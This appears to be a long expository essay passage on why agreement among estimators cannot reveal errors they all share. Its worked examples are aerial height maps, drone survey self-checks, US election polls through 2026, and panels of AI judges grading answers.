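In field studies, researchers know the truth to varying degrees. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz had no surveyed heights for the desert and forest they mapped, so they couldn't measure an error shared by all the maps. A recent test of drone surveys had satellite positions for the cameras and, at one site, surveyed points on the ground. Pollsters can compare their estimates with the results of hundreds of past elections, so elections provide the best field evidence on how large shared errors are.

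### Ten maps of a desert

The desert maps came from four aerial photographs, A, B, C and D, of the Twenty-Nine Palms region of California, taken from about 2,000 metres up. To make a height map from two photographs, a program finds the same spot on the ground in both and calculates its height from the difference in viewing angle. Starting from A and looking for matches in B gives the map AB, and the reverse gives a similar but not identical map, BA, so four photographs give twelve maps. An automatic check rejected BD and DB because their heights differed by more than a metre everywhere, which left ten.

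The maps have a height every 38 centimetres, and Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz used the 940,010 points where all ten maps had one. Errors at neighbouring points are related, but they found in their technical report that the relation disappears about five points, or two metres, away. The sample is therefore worth something like 40,000 independent patches of ground. That is enough data, but they had only 45 equations for 55 unknowns.

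Their first solution used the *paired-error model*, the earlier assumption that only the two maps from the same photographs have related errors. The technical report defends setting the other error products to zero on the grounds that a step before the matching confines matching errors to particular lines across the images. These lines run in different directions for different pairs of photographs, so the errors should be only weakly related. But this argument covers only matching errors. A mistake about camera A's position would affect both AB and AC, since both use photograph A.

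The second solution used ℓ1-minimisation, with no information about which maps were paired. The largest error products were still those within the five pairs. Some of the products that the paired-error model sets to zero were about a fifth as large, and some were negative.

The table compares the two solutions, in square metres, and adds a third from Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz's draft of the same paper. The last column is the disagreement between the two maps in each pair, calculated from the published variances and correlations.

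| Pair | Variances, paired-error model | Variances, ℓ1, published | Variances, ℓ1, draft | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, BA | 0.048, 0.053 | 0.044, 0.046 | 0.055, 0.061 | 0.050 |
| AC, CA | 0.054, 0.054 | 0.056, 0.056 | 0.048, 0.048 | 0.046 |
| AD, DA | 0.041, 0.036 | 0.036, 0.031 | 0.049, 0.043 | 0.042 |
| BC, CB | 0.115, 0.108 | 0.114, 0.108 | 0.126, 0.119 | 0.060 |
| CD, DC | 0.104, 0.089 | 0.100, 0.085 | 0.111, 0.093 | 0.058 |

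The published variances correspond to typical errors of 18 to 34 centimetres. The draft and published ℓ1 solutions differ, although the data were apparently the same, since the paired-error results are identical in both versions. AB is less precise than AC in the draft but more precise in the published version. Yet all three solutions imply almost the same disagreement between AB and BA. From the published version to the draft, the variances of AB and BA rise by 0.011 and 0.015, and their error product rises by about 0.013, the average of the two. These real data therefore show the change a_i + a_j that the earlier proof identified as invisible.

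The published version requires the variances to be positive and the draft doesn't. That can't be the whole explanation, because the draft's variances were positive anyway, and adding a requirement that a unique best solution already meets doesn't change that solution. Whatever the reason, the photographs give no reason to prefer one column over another.

Two other results give little support to the assumption that errors are sparse. About twelve of the 55 unknowns came out practically zero, but ten zeros are guaranteed whatever the errors are like, because a linear program with 45 equations always has a best solution with at most 45 nonzero unknowns. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz also got the same answer from each of ten randomly chosen sets of 45 equations. This checks the arithmetic but not the assumption, because every such set contains the same information.

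### Removing the relative bias

In the technical report, Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz applied the paired-error model before and after removing each map's bias relative to the collection. Before the removal, AC had a variance of 0.099 m², nearly as high as that of the worst pair, BC and CB. Afterwards its variance was 0.054 m², about the same as AB's. Its error product with CA fell by almost the same amount, 0.045 m². If AC and CA shared an offset of about 21 centimetres from the other maps, removing it would produce both drops, because 0.21² is about 0.045.

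As a check, they merged each pair of maps and looked at the results. The AC pair did seem better than the BC pair, though worse than the AD pair, and they took this as evidence that removing the bias is useful. Raising a whole map doesn't change the shapes on it, so a visual check is reasonable here, but it can't show whether AC and CA were 21 centimetres off or the other eight maps were.

### A forest and some very small patches

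The desert photographs came from a high-quality mapping camera. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz also tried a harder case, using four consecutive photographs of the tree canopy in Duke Forest, North Carolina, taken with an ordinary digital camera. They made twenty maps from the green and near-infrared images. ℓ1-minimisation again gave large error products for the maps that belonged together. The estimated error variance was about 2.0 m², compared with 0.1 m² for the desert, so typical errors were about 1.4 metres instead of 0.3. This increase was in the expected direction, since a worse camera and a rougher surface should produce more scatter.

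They also averaged over smaller and smaller areas of the desert to find where the method fails. On a patch of ten by ten points, it still gave possible values. On a patch of five by five, it gave one map a variance of 0.1 m² and another a variance of 0.00001 m², with an impossible correlation of 30 between their errors. The method fails at that size because errors are correlated over about five points, so the patch contains little more than one independent observation of each map. Any two errors then appear correlated by chance, which violates the sparsity assumption.

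### Is self-consistency strong evidence?

Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz offer the "self-consistent character" of their error reconstruction "as strong evidence for its correctness". They mean mainly that the solution recovered the five pairs without using any information about them.

This is some evidence that the method can find which maps err together, but the pairs are easy to find. By the paired-error figures, AB and BA disagree by 0.050 m², while AB and AC disagree by 0.048 + 0.054, or about 0.10 m². Every map disagrees least with its partner, so anyone could pick out the pairs from a list of the 45 disagreements without solving for the errors.

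Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz mention a second sign of consistency: the more precise a map is, the less its errors correlate with its partner's. But if two maps have the same variance σ² and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their disagreement is

D = 2σ²(1 − ρ), so ρ = 1 − D/(2σ²).

The disagreement within pairs, D, varied only from about 0.04 to 0.06 m², while the variances more than tripled from the best map to the worst. With D nearly constant, ρ has to rise with σ². A solution that overestimates a pair's variance will also overestimate its correlation, so ρ rises with σ² in wrong solutions as well as right ones. The draft's numbers show nearly the same pattern.

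An error that all the maps share would not change either sign, so self-consistency is moderate evidence about the structure of the scatter but none about accuracy.

The nearest thing to a check against known heights is what they call a "cheating" experiment, which Schultz and other colleagues had run earlier on similar data. They generated artificial photographs from an average map, ran these through the map-making system and compared the resulting maps with the original. The errors became unrelated after about two metres, as in the label-free analysis, which supports the estimate of that distance. But the artificial photographs had none of the real camera's faults, so the experiment couldn't reveal a fault that affected all the real maps.

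### Drone surveys that check themselves

Companies use drone photographs to build three-dimensional models of bridges, facades and mine shafts, and they often deliver the models without surveyed points to check them against. They can instead test a model on photographs that weren't used to build it. *Hold-Out Self-Validation Cannot Certify the Accuracy of Photogrammetric Reconstructions* (Asadi, 2026) compares the results of this test with independent measurements.

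The software starts with overlapping photographs and works out where each camera was, which way it pointed and where many points in the scene lie. The test then withholds a tenth of the images and estimates the camera's position and direction again for each one, using only points that at least two of the remaining images also show. The score is the share of withheld images for which the new and original estimates agree to within 1, 3 and 5 degrees, averaged over the three limits. Images the software can't place again are excluded, so a score of 1.00 means that every withheld image it could place was within one degree of its original estimate.

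The two estimates are not independent, because the withheld image helped determine the points' positions. Asadi gives a small example in which one camera's direction is wrong by 4 degrees. The test would measure the full 4 degrees if the points had been located without that camera. When the camera is used to locate them, their positions shift to partly fit its mistake, and the test measures an error of only 2.1 degrees.

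Asadi measured the real errors by building the models without satellite positions and then comparing the camera positions with satellite data. For three of the four main surveys, these data were accurate to between one and three centimetres. Before the comparison, Asadi shifted, rotated and resized each model to fit the satellite positions as closely as possible. The remaining error was in the shape of the camera layout, which is precision error in Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz's geometric sense. The test therefore involved only the kind of error that label-free methods are supposed to be good at finding.

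The score did not detect the shared bias. Asadi thinned five surveys by keeping every second image, every third and so on up to every twentieth, which gave 40 models with a score, all of them 1.00. At one site, Helenenschacht, the position error ranged from 8 to 45 centimetres, a factor of 5.9. In a survey of the Tuniu river in Taiwan, it ranged from 1.2 to 6.2 metres. Some of these errors are doubtful, because a few models had only three to five images and one survey had satellite positions good only to within metres. But Asadi also tested 106 deliberately degraded models of 13 scenes with laser-scanner references, and all of them scored 1.00, with errors of up to 6.6 metres.

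Part of the problem is that a one-degree limit is very loose, since the median rotation errors in the thinned models were all below 0.1 degrees. Yet using the median instead of the score helped little, because its correlation with the true error was 0.20 over the 40 models. The larger problem is that removing images makes a model weaker without making it internally inconsistent.

These degradations were artificial, but Asadi also tested 30 benchmark scenes that were hard or easy to begin with. The score separated scenes where the software failed from scenes where it worked. But among the 21 scenes that received a score, it stayed between 0.95 and 1.00 while a benchmark measure of accuracy ranged from 0.11 to 0.75. Asadi then ran five versions of the software on a set of these scenes and used the score to predict which of two versions was more accurate. These predictions were correct 51% of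 the time.

### Invisible errors and errors that a test misses

The worst case in the paper is a model from a second survey of the Tuniu river, for which Asadi had scrambled the matches between images in 90% of the image pairs. Only one of the model's 226 cameras was within five metres of its true position, even under an alignment designed to ignore outliers, and the score was 1.00. *Reprojection error*, a more common measure of quality, did even worse. It is the distance between where a point appears in a photograph and where the model predicts it should appear. In a set of 16 models scrambled to different degrees, it tended to be lower for the catastrophic models than for the acceptable ones.

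Scrambling the matches changes the data a great deal, and other tests that use only the photographs can detect the damage, so this case is not an example of the limit proved earlier. When Asadi ran the software twice on the same scrambled data, it usually produced two different models, while two runs on intact data agreed closely. The standard test also improved when the points for each withheld image came from the original list of matches. The score then fell below 0.95 for 14 of 18 scrambled models, up from 4, and stayed at 1.00 for all seven intact ones.

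Scale, by contrast, is an exact invariance. If the whole scene and all the cameras become 6% larger together, every photograph stays the same. In Asadi's small example, this moved the points by an average of 7 centimetres, but the test gave an error of exactly zero. A better test of the photographs alone would not help, because they contain no information about the change.

| Error | Effect on the photographs | Result of comparing models |
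|---|---|---|
| Whole scene shifted, rotated or resized | none | never visible if every model has it |
| Scene slightly bent or stretched because of a wrong camera model | small, and the software can absorb it | invisible if every run repeats it |
| Cameras misplaced because of scrambled matches | large | missed by the standard score, usually visible in a second run |

The middle row matters most in practice, and Helenenschacht is an example. The site has five surveyed ground points that the software never used. Asadi located them in eleven models and compared their heights with the survey. The points were off vertically by an average of 0.23 metres in three models and 1.5 to 1.9 metres in the other eight, which came from an older set of image matches. After Asadi subtracted each model's own average offset, the remaining error was 0.08 to 0.13 metres in all eleven.

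The cause was the focal length, which the software estimates from the photographs along with everything else. For a camera looking straight down, a point at sideways distance X and depth d appears in the image at a distance of

f × X/d

from the center, where f is the focal length. Increasing both f and d by 1% leaves this unchanged. If every camera looked exactly straight down, the photographs could not distinguish a longer focal length from lower ground. Real cameras tilt slightly, so the photographs contain a little information about f, but not enough. Across the eleven models, the offset followed the focal length almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.99. It changed by 1.1 centimetres per pixel of focal length, close to the 1.2 that the geometry predicts.

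All eleven models scored 1.00. The three newer ones agreed with one another to within millimetres, and all three had the same offset of 0.23 metres. Estimating their error from their disagreement would have understated it by a factor of about a hundred. Comparing the newer models with the older ones would have shown a relative bias of more than a metre, but not which group was closer to the truth.

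The same geometry applies to the desert maps. From 2,000 metres up, an error of one part in a thousand in the focal length would make every map about two metres too high or too low, several times the scatter that Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz estimated. Their mapping camera was probably better calibrated than that, but they couldn't have confirmed this by comparing the maps.

Asadi's evidence is limited because only one site had surveyed ground points, the worst models came from deliberate scrambling, and nobody knows how often such failures happen in routine work.

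### Polls and the elections that followed

Election polls offer far more cases. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 US state elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. They used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, when few voters were still changing their minds. For each poll, they took the Republican's share of support for the two main candidates and subtracted the Republican's share of the vote.

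The root mean squared error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most reported margins of error imply. A 95% margin of error based on simple random sampling contained the result for only 73% of Senate polls.

Over all the elections, the errors averaged close to zero, so the polls didn't consistently favour one party. Each poll might still have had a large error of its own, or all the polls in an election might have erred together, in different directions in different elections. To distinguish these cases, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted a model in which each poll scatters around the true vote share plus a bias shared by all polls of that election. They could estimate the bias because they knew the vote share. Before an election, pollsters can observe only the sum of the vote share and the bias, as in the earlier argument about moving the truth.

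| | Senate | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the shared bias, in points | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Scatter around it (standard deviation) | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The researchers tested the model on simulated polls with no bias. It estimated a shared bias of about 0.2 points, so the method alone does not explain the larger figures in the table.

The average Senate race in the data had about seven polls. If their errors were independent, averaging the polls would reduce a scatter of 2.8 points to about 1.1 points. The differences between the polls could reveal only that 1.1-point error. The shared bias is about twice as large, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

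In the terms used earlier, this is a shared error that varies from item to item, with each election as an item. Some of this error is also shared across elections. When polls of a state's Senate race overstated a party's support, polls of its governor's race that year tended to do the same, with a correlation of 0.45. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters miss the same hard-to-reach people, correct for this in similar ways and use similar rules to predict who will vote. Unexpected turnout would then bias all their polls.

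### Close agreement in 2024

*An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), the latest formal review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, measures errors in the *margin*, which is one candidate's lead over the other. An error of one point in a candidate's share of the two-party vote is an error of two points in the margin, so the review's figures must be halved before they are compared with those above.

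They report two averages for each year. The average absolute error ignores the direction of each miss. The average signed error is positive if the polls were too favourable to the Democrat overall, and misses in opposite directions cancel. If the two averages are nearly the same size, almost all the polls erred in the same direction.

| National presidential polls | Signed error | Absolute error |
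|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −3.3 | 3.9 |
| 2004 | +1.4 | 2.3 |
| 2008 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2012 | −3.0 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | +1.0 | 2.1 |
| 2020 | +3.7 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | +2.5 | 2.6 |

In 2008, the polls' errors canceled almost completely, so their average was nearly perfect. Averaging helped very little in 2012, 2020 and 2024.

Polls in the seven swing states agreed unusually closely in 2024. The typical spread within a state was 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. The polls were also more accurate than in 2020, but they were still too favourable to Kamala Harris by an average of 2.0 points. If their errors had been independent, the average of the 27 or so polls in each state should have been off by less than half a point.

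Some observers suspected *herding*, in which pollsters adjust their results to match what others have published. If this were common, polls would be closer to earlier polls than to later ones. Pasek and colleagues found this pattern for only one firm. They think the polls agreed because pollsters had adopted similar methods, especially *weighting*, which counts some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the electorate. When the reviewers weighted the raw data from several polls to the same demographic targets, the spread fell from 7.6 points to 4.0, but the average error was still 5.5 points in the Democrats' favour. Pasek and colleagues warn that similar methods can "amplify shared blind spots".

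### The direction changes in 2026

After underestimating Donald Trump in three presidential elections, pollsters worried mainly about underestimating Republicans again. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) concludes that polls for the November 2026 congressional elections generally got the direction of the election right but understated the Democrats' advantage. According to *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026), in races with nearly complete counts, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average, and did so in 18 of 22 Senate races. In Georgia the polls were off by almost 10 points.

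Not all of this error was shared. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared the final polls of five firms in six close Senate races and found average errors from 2.1 to 7.2 points. Some firms polled only four of the six races, so the comparison is rough. But every error of more than five points was in the same direction.

*Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that the final polling average for the national House vote had Democrats ahead by 8.9 points, while early counts pointed to a lead of about 13. The firm AtlasIntel had put the lead at 14.1. A method that treats the median as correct, as ℓ1-minimisation does for average errors, would have assigned AtlasIntel a large bias, even though it was one of the most accurate firms.

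Morris, who runs his own poll, mostly blames the models pollsters use to predict who will vote. In his September and October surveys, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. The surveys had apparently reached the right people, and the models then gave too much weight to those who had voted regularly in the past. He concedes that this comparison can't rule out every other explanation. For example, Trump voters who had switched sides may have been less willing to answer surveys.

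Pollsters' remedy for the earlier misses may have contributed to the new one. Rothschild reports that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 were weighted by party or past vote, partly to correct for missing Republicans. Such weights can make a sample look too much like the previous electorate, and if most pollsters use them, most will be wrong in the same way when turnout changes.

A numerical correction would have failed too. The 2024 polls overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points across all offices. Subtracting that bias from the 2026 polls would have increased the average miss from 3.5 points to about 6. A correction based on earlier midterms would have changed almost nothing, since the average errors were 0.1 points in 2018 and 0.6 in the other direction in 2022.

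## AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers who use AI judges often have no equivalent of an election result, which eventually shows how far off the polls were. Many of them use several judges and treat agreement as a sign that the grades are correct.

Judges often return labels, such as "valid" and "invalid", instead of numbers. For labels, disagreement means the share of items on which two judges differ. If there are only two labels, two judges differ exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. With error rates ε_1 and ε_2, and with both judges wrong on a share c of the items,

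D = ε_1 + ε_2 − 2c.

This is the earlier equation for squared errors, with the labels written as 0 and 1. Every wrong answer then has a squared error of 1, so M_11 is the error rate ε_1 and M_12 is c. When both judges are wrong, they give the same wrong label, so the item looks just like one that both got right. If each judge has an error rate ε of at most 50%, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0, if they always err together, to 2ε, if they never do.

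| Error rate of each judge | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% | 10% |

As with numerical predictors, disagreement between the judges sets a minimum for their error rate but no useful maximum. Here, at least one judge must be wrong on 5% or more of the items.

### Three independent judges, two solutions

Suppose three judges accept or reject each answer, and their errors are independent both among the good answers and among the bad ones. Their verdicts can form eight patterns, such as accept, accept, reject. The frequencies of these patterns add up to one, so they give seven independent equations for seven unknowns: the share of good answers, and each judge's accuracy on good and on bad answers.

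Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues prove that these equations have exactly two solutions, which differ by the label swap described earlier. If 60% of the answers are good, and the first judge accepts 90% of the good ones and rejects 80% of the bad ones, then in the other solution 40% of the answers are good, and the same judge accepts 20% of the good ones and rejects 10% of the bad ones. The judge accepts 62% of all answers in both solutions. (The paper's formula for the swap exchanges the two accuracies but does not subtract them from one, which would change the 62% to 38%.) As before, assuming that most judges do better than chance rules out the second solution.

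The same paper proposes a test of independence that needs only three judges. The share of good answers solves a quadratic equation, so its formula contains a square root. The true share must be a fraction, because it is the number of good answers divided by the sample size. If the square root doesn't simplify to a fraction, the judges' errors can't have been independent in that sample. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues call this a nearly perfect detector but concede that it has limited practical use because real samples always contain some correlation.

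The detector can also miss a mistake that all the judges share, because the equations can recover the judges' mistaken classification. If all three judges treat long answers as good and their other mistakes are independent, the solution is the share of long answers. That share is a valid fraction, so the detector doesn't respond.

### When disagreement equalled error

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same pictures, changing only the random starting point or the order of the pictures. On new pictures without labels, the two networks disagreed about as often as each was wrong. The error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. For networks trained on separate sets of pictures, as in Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), it was between 0.9 and 1 times the disagreement rate.

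Jiang and colleagues explain this with a condition called *calibration*. Suppose we train the network many times and record what share of the runs gives each label to each picture. The shares are calibrated if labels chosen by 80% of the runs are correct 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. They prove that when the shares are calibrated, the average disagreement between runs equals the average error rate.

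Suppose that for each picture in a group, 80% of the runs answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". Two runs then disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the pictures. If 80% of the pictures show cats, a single run is wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them. If only 60% show cats, a single run is wrong on 44%, but two runs still disagree on 32%.

For two labels, D can equal ε only if c is ε/2, as in the middle row of the table above. Calibration therefore replaces one assumption about shared errors with another. Instead of assuming that two networks share no more errors than chance would produce, we assume that they share half their errors. We need labels to check this on new data. Jiang and colleagues found that the condition often held in practice but did not prove why it should. The equality also failed for some changes in the type of data, for example when networks trained on photographs had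 to classify cartoons or sketches.

If every run makes the same mistake on a picture, 100% of the runs choose a wrong label, which violates calibration. Data from 2025 suggest that AI judges do this.

### What disagreement can prove

Corrada-Emmanuel's logical approach, introduced earlier, needs neither independence nor calibration. It raises an alarm when no possible answer key would let all the graders reach a required accuracy, so it never raises one when the graders agree completely.

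The earlier example with 25 comparisons comes from MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing AI judges. The first two rows of this table are the published totals, and the third is one possible answer key.

| | A better | B better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' grades | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4's grades | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Most the researchers could have right | 5 of 6 | 10 of 15 | 4 of 4 |
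| Most GPT-4 could have right | 4 of 6 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 |

Under this key, both graders can be right on at least two thirds of the items in every category. Corrada-Emmanuel's maximum of about 46%, quoted earlier, is inconsistent with the published totals.

To find the correct limit, suppose both graders must be right on at least a share x of each category. A grader who chose "A better" only four times can't have more than four of those items right, so x times the true number of A wins is at most 4. Similarly, x times the number of B wins is at most 10, and x times the number of ties is at most 3. The three true counts add up to 25, so 25x ≤ 17 and x is at most 68%. Because the counts are whole numbers, the highest achievable value is two thirds. The alarm is therefore justified only if the required accuracy is above about 67%.

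The companion paper *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) also gives the number of times each pair of verdicts occurred, but these counts don't lower the limit. In one possible answer key, A wins the six items for which either grader chose A. The ties are the three items that both graders called ties, plus one of the six that the researchers called a tie and GPT-4 gave to B. B wins the rest. Under this key, both graders are right on at least two thirds of the items in every category.

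Pair counts can matter in other cases. If two graders each call ten items wins for A and the other ten ties, their totals match and show no sign of error. But if they never give the same verdict on the same item, at most one of them can be right on more than half the items.

Compared with a vote of human experts, GPT-4 was right on only one of the seven ties, or 14%. A user who required 50% would have been right to worry, but couldn't have proved the shortfall from the graders' totals. Shared errors can stop the alarm from going off, but they can't cause a false alarm, because the possible answer keys include those on which both graders are wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the alarm to a smoke detector, which can't identify what is burning.

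### Fourteen judges and 453 invalid comments

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured how often AI judges miss the same errors. They asked 14 models to write comments to help students fix 366 faulty Python programs. All 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts checked the comments from six of the models, which took about 200 hours for five of those models. The experts found that 453 of 5,973 comments (7.6%) were invalid because they gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't there.

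Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but less than 25% of the invalid ones. This is hard to see from their overall accuracy, because a judge that approved every comment would be right 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also rejected the most valid ones.

All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid comments. (A figure caption in the same paper gives about 29%.) This alone doesn't show that they err together, because judges that catch very little will often all miss the same comment by chance. If each judge independently caught 10% of the invalid comments, all 14 would miss 23%, but if each caught 25%, all 14 would miss only 2%. Clearer evidence is that all 14 caught the same 2% of the invalid comments, which would practically never happen if their errors were independent and their detection rates this low. Evidently the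 same mistakes tend to be easy or hard for all of them.

We can also use these figures to estimate how much unanimous approval reduces the risk that a comment is invalid. All 14 judges approved about 3,200 of the valid comments (58%) and about 120 of the invalid ones. So about one in 28 of the unanimously approved comments was invalid, compared with one in 13 of all comments, which means unanimous approval cut the risk only by about half. These numbers are approximate because some judges failed to return usable verdicts. If the judges had been calibrated in Jiang and colleagues' sense, none of the unanimously approved comments would have been invalid.

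Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. The worst single judge was off by up to 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote was off by up to 4.8 points, after they repaired some of the missing verdicts. Rejecting any comment that at least four judges had rejected reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. But they needed human labels to choose the threshold of four, and the rule still caught only 31% of the invalid comments.

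They also tried to correct for the judges' leniency with a statistical model. Let e be the share of a model's comments that are invalid, t the share of valid comments that a judge approves, and u the share of invalid comments that the judge approves. The judge then approves a share

t − e(t − u)

of that model's comments. With 14 models and 14 judges, there are 196 approval rates and only 42 unknowns, which looks like more than enough data. Yet without any human labels the estimates were off by as much as 15.8 points.

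This is because the formula contains e and t − u only as a product, so we can double every model's share of invalid comments and halve every judge's t − u without changing any approval rate. Suppose a judge approves 97% of valid comments and 80% of invalid ones, and two models have 5% and 15% invalid comments. The approval rates are 96.15% and 94.45%. They are exactly the same if the models have 10% and 30% invalid comments and the judge approves 88.5% of invalid comments. Adding models or judges doesn't help, because the same change works for all of them at once. With human labels for five of the six models, the largest error on the sixth fell to an average of 1.2 points.

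Jain and colleagues studied only one task, and judges may be less lenient on others. But the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong in an experiment mentioned earlier suggest that the pattern isn't confined to program comments. *CARE* reports a cruder shared error. The judges saw a question, the correct answer and a worthless response, such as a single semicolon or the words "Thought process:". Depending on the response, a majority vote accepted it as correct in 44% to 67% of cases.

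### Can a method separate quality from shared errors?

*CARE* is the strongest challenge to the idea that shared errors cannot be detected without labels. It describes a method for separating true quality from *confounders*, which are other features that influence several judges at once, such as the length of an answer. The paper reports that the method does this without access to correct answers and reduces error by up to 26.8%.

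The version for numerical scores inverts the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and splits the result into two parts. One part is sparse and contains direct links between particular judges. The other can be described by a few hidden factors, each of which influences many judges. The method picks one of these factors to represent quality and weights the judges by how strongly they are linked to it. A second version, for labels and preferences, divides the judges into three groups and uses products of scores from all three.

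The improvement is real but usually smaller than the headline figure, which comes from a comparison with majority voting on one dataset. Simple averaging did much better than voting on that dataset, and the improvement over averaging was about 9%. Across the six scoring datasets, the method beat the best competing method by 3% to 25%. On preferences and other labels, results depended on the version of the method. For one set of human preferences, the first version was right 54% of the time, majority voting 63%, and the second version 70%.

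The method isn't entirely label-free either. In the experiments, the researchers chose its settings using the correct answers for 15% of the data.

The more basic issue is which factor represents quality. Under the first version's guarantee, the data determine the factors only up to sign and order. The calculation may therefore return "quality" and "length" without showing which is which, or whether a high value is good or bad. By default, the method takes the strongest factor as quality. The alternatives are to compare the factors with a small set of human ratings or to choose a factor that influences all the judges about equally.

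On the scoring datasets, the strongest factor matched the human ratings best, but the rule fails in a simulation in the same paper. Of every twelve simulated judges, eight responded only to a confounder, three only to quality and one to both. As the confounder grew stronger, the first version's accuracy fell to chance. The second version stayed accurate, but the researchers gave it the correct grouping of the judges and used a few labelled items to identify the quality factor.

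The guarantee also assumes that the factors are *orthogonal*, meaning that the sum of q_j c_j over all the judges is zero, where q_j is judge j's link to quality and c_j is its link to the confounder. If every judge gives better answers higher scores, every q_j has the same sign, and the sum can be zero only if the confounder raises some judges' scores and lowers others'. A confounder that makes every judge overrate long answers violates the assumption. *CARE* proves that small violations do little harm, but an error that all the judges share equally isn't a small violation. If the judges also respond equally to quality, the covariances contain only the sum of the two variances, T + v, as in triple collocation.

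In one experiment, the researchers added two deliberately bad judges to a panel of ten AI judges and two people. Both were simple programs, and at least one of them was sensitive to length. The method found a second factor that strongly influenced one of the programs and one small AI model but hardly affected most of the other judges. A confounder that affects only a minority of the panel is comparatively easy to find because it makes those judges disagree with the rest.

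Another test in the paper involves something closer to a shared bias. Researchers added emojis or a fake citation to answers without changing their meaning, and measured how much the combined scores moved. Emojis moved the scores an average of 0.51 points on a ten-point scale with simple averaging, and 0.38 with *CARE*'s method. For fake citations, the figures were 0.33 and 0.23. Some of the movement may be random, but most of it remained after the correction. Of the worthless responses, the second version rejected all the semicolons and all the cases of "Thought process:", but it still accepted between 37% and 50% of each of the other four kinds.

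The paper doesn't discuss constant offsets, but its equations show that neither version can detect one that all the judges share. If every judge adds two points to every score, no covariance changes, so the first version finds the same factors and gives the judges the same weights. If those weights add up to one, the weighted average of the scores is also two points too high. In the second version, the offset raises the average scores of all the hidden groups by two points and leaves each answer in the same group.

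### Asking another reviewer

Companies that label data often ask another person or AI model to review a doubtful label. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, examine what happens if the reviewers share a bias, such as a preference for the longer of two answers or for the one they see first. Swapping the order of the answers can reveal the second bias.

Suppose 70% of the labels are correct, and reviewers approve 90% of the correct ones. Half of the wrong labels fit a shared bias, and reviewers approve 90% of these too. They approve 30% of the other wrong labels, so they approve 60% of wrong labels overall. If we treat approvals as independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 90/60, or 1.5. To account for the bias, we have to track the two kinds of wrong label separately.

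| Approvals in a row | Chance that the label is correct, assuming independence | Chance that the label is correct, allowing for the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 78% | 78% |
| 3 | 89% | 82% |
| 10 | 99% | 82% |

The two calculations agree after one approval. With more approvals, the first approaches 100% while the second levels off at 82% (70/85), because further approvals only rule out wrong labels that don't fit the bias. A correct label and a wrong one that fits the bias produce the same reviews, so no number of reviews can distinguish them. Yang and colleagues call this *aliasing*.

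They propose replacing the request for approval with another step, such as requesting a new label or sending the item to a final arbitrator. They show that a new label can sometimes resolve the ambiguity, but only if its chance of matching the old label depends on whether the old label was correct. A new annotator with the same bias may repeat the mistake.

Yang and colleagues' method calculates which step is worth its cost. In experiments where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, it reduced expected loss by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. Planning several steps ahead reduced the loss by 10.05% compared with planning only one. In a test on a fact-checking dataset, the method made no labelling errors and cost 2.67% less than separate tracking.

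These calculations require knowing how common the bias is and how it affects the reviewers. In the example above, the 82% depends on the assumption that half of the wrong labels fit the bias. If all of them did, even a thousand approvals would leave the chance at 70%. The approvals don't reveal what share of the wrong labels fit the bias, so that number has to come from another source.

### When people make the same mistake

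Human labels don't reveal an AI judge's error if the people who supplied them make the same error. This matters for tests that use agreement among people as the standard for an AI judge. One such test, from *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), measures how well three human labels for each item agree, allowing for chance. It then replaces one of the three with an AI model's label and measures agreement again. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. About 100 items are often enough.

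Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. In 49 of the 71 cases, agreement was higher with the model than without it. The researchers suggest that in such cases the model is a better choice than another person from the same group.

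That is reasonable if people's errors are mostly random. If they aren't, higher agreement can be a sign of a worse model. For example, if 80% of people make the same mistake on each of a set of yes-or-no items, two people chosen at random agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the items. A model that always makes the mistake agrees with a random person 80% of the time, while a model that is always right agrees only 20% of the time, so the model that is always wrong does better on the test.

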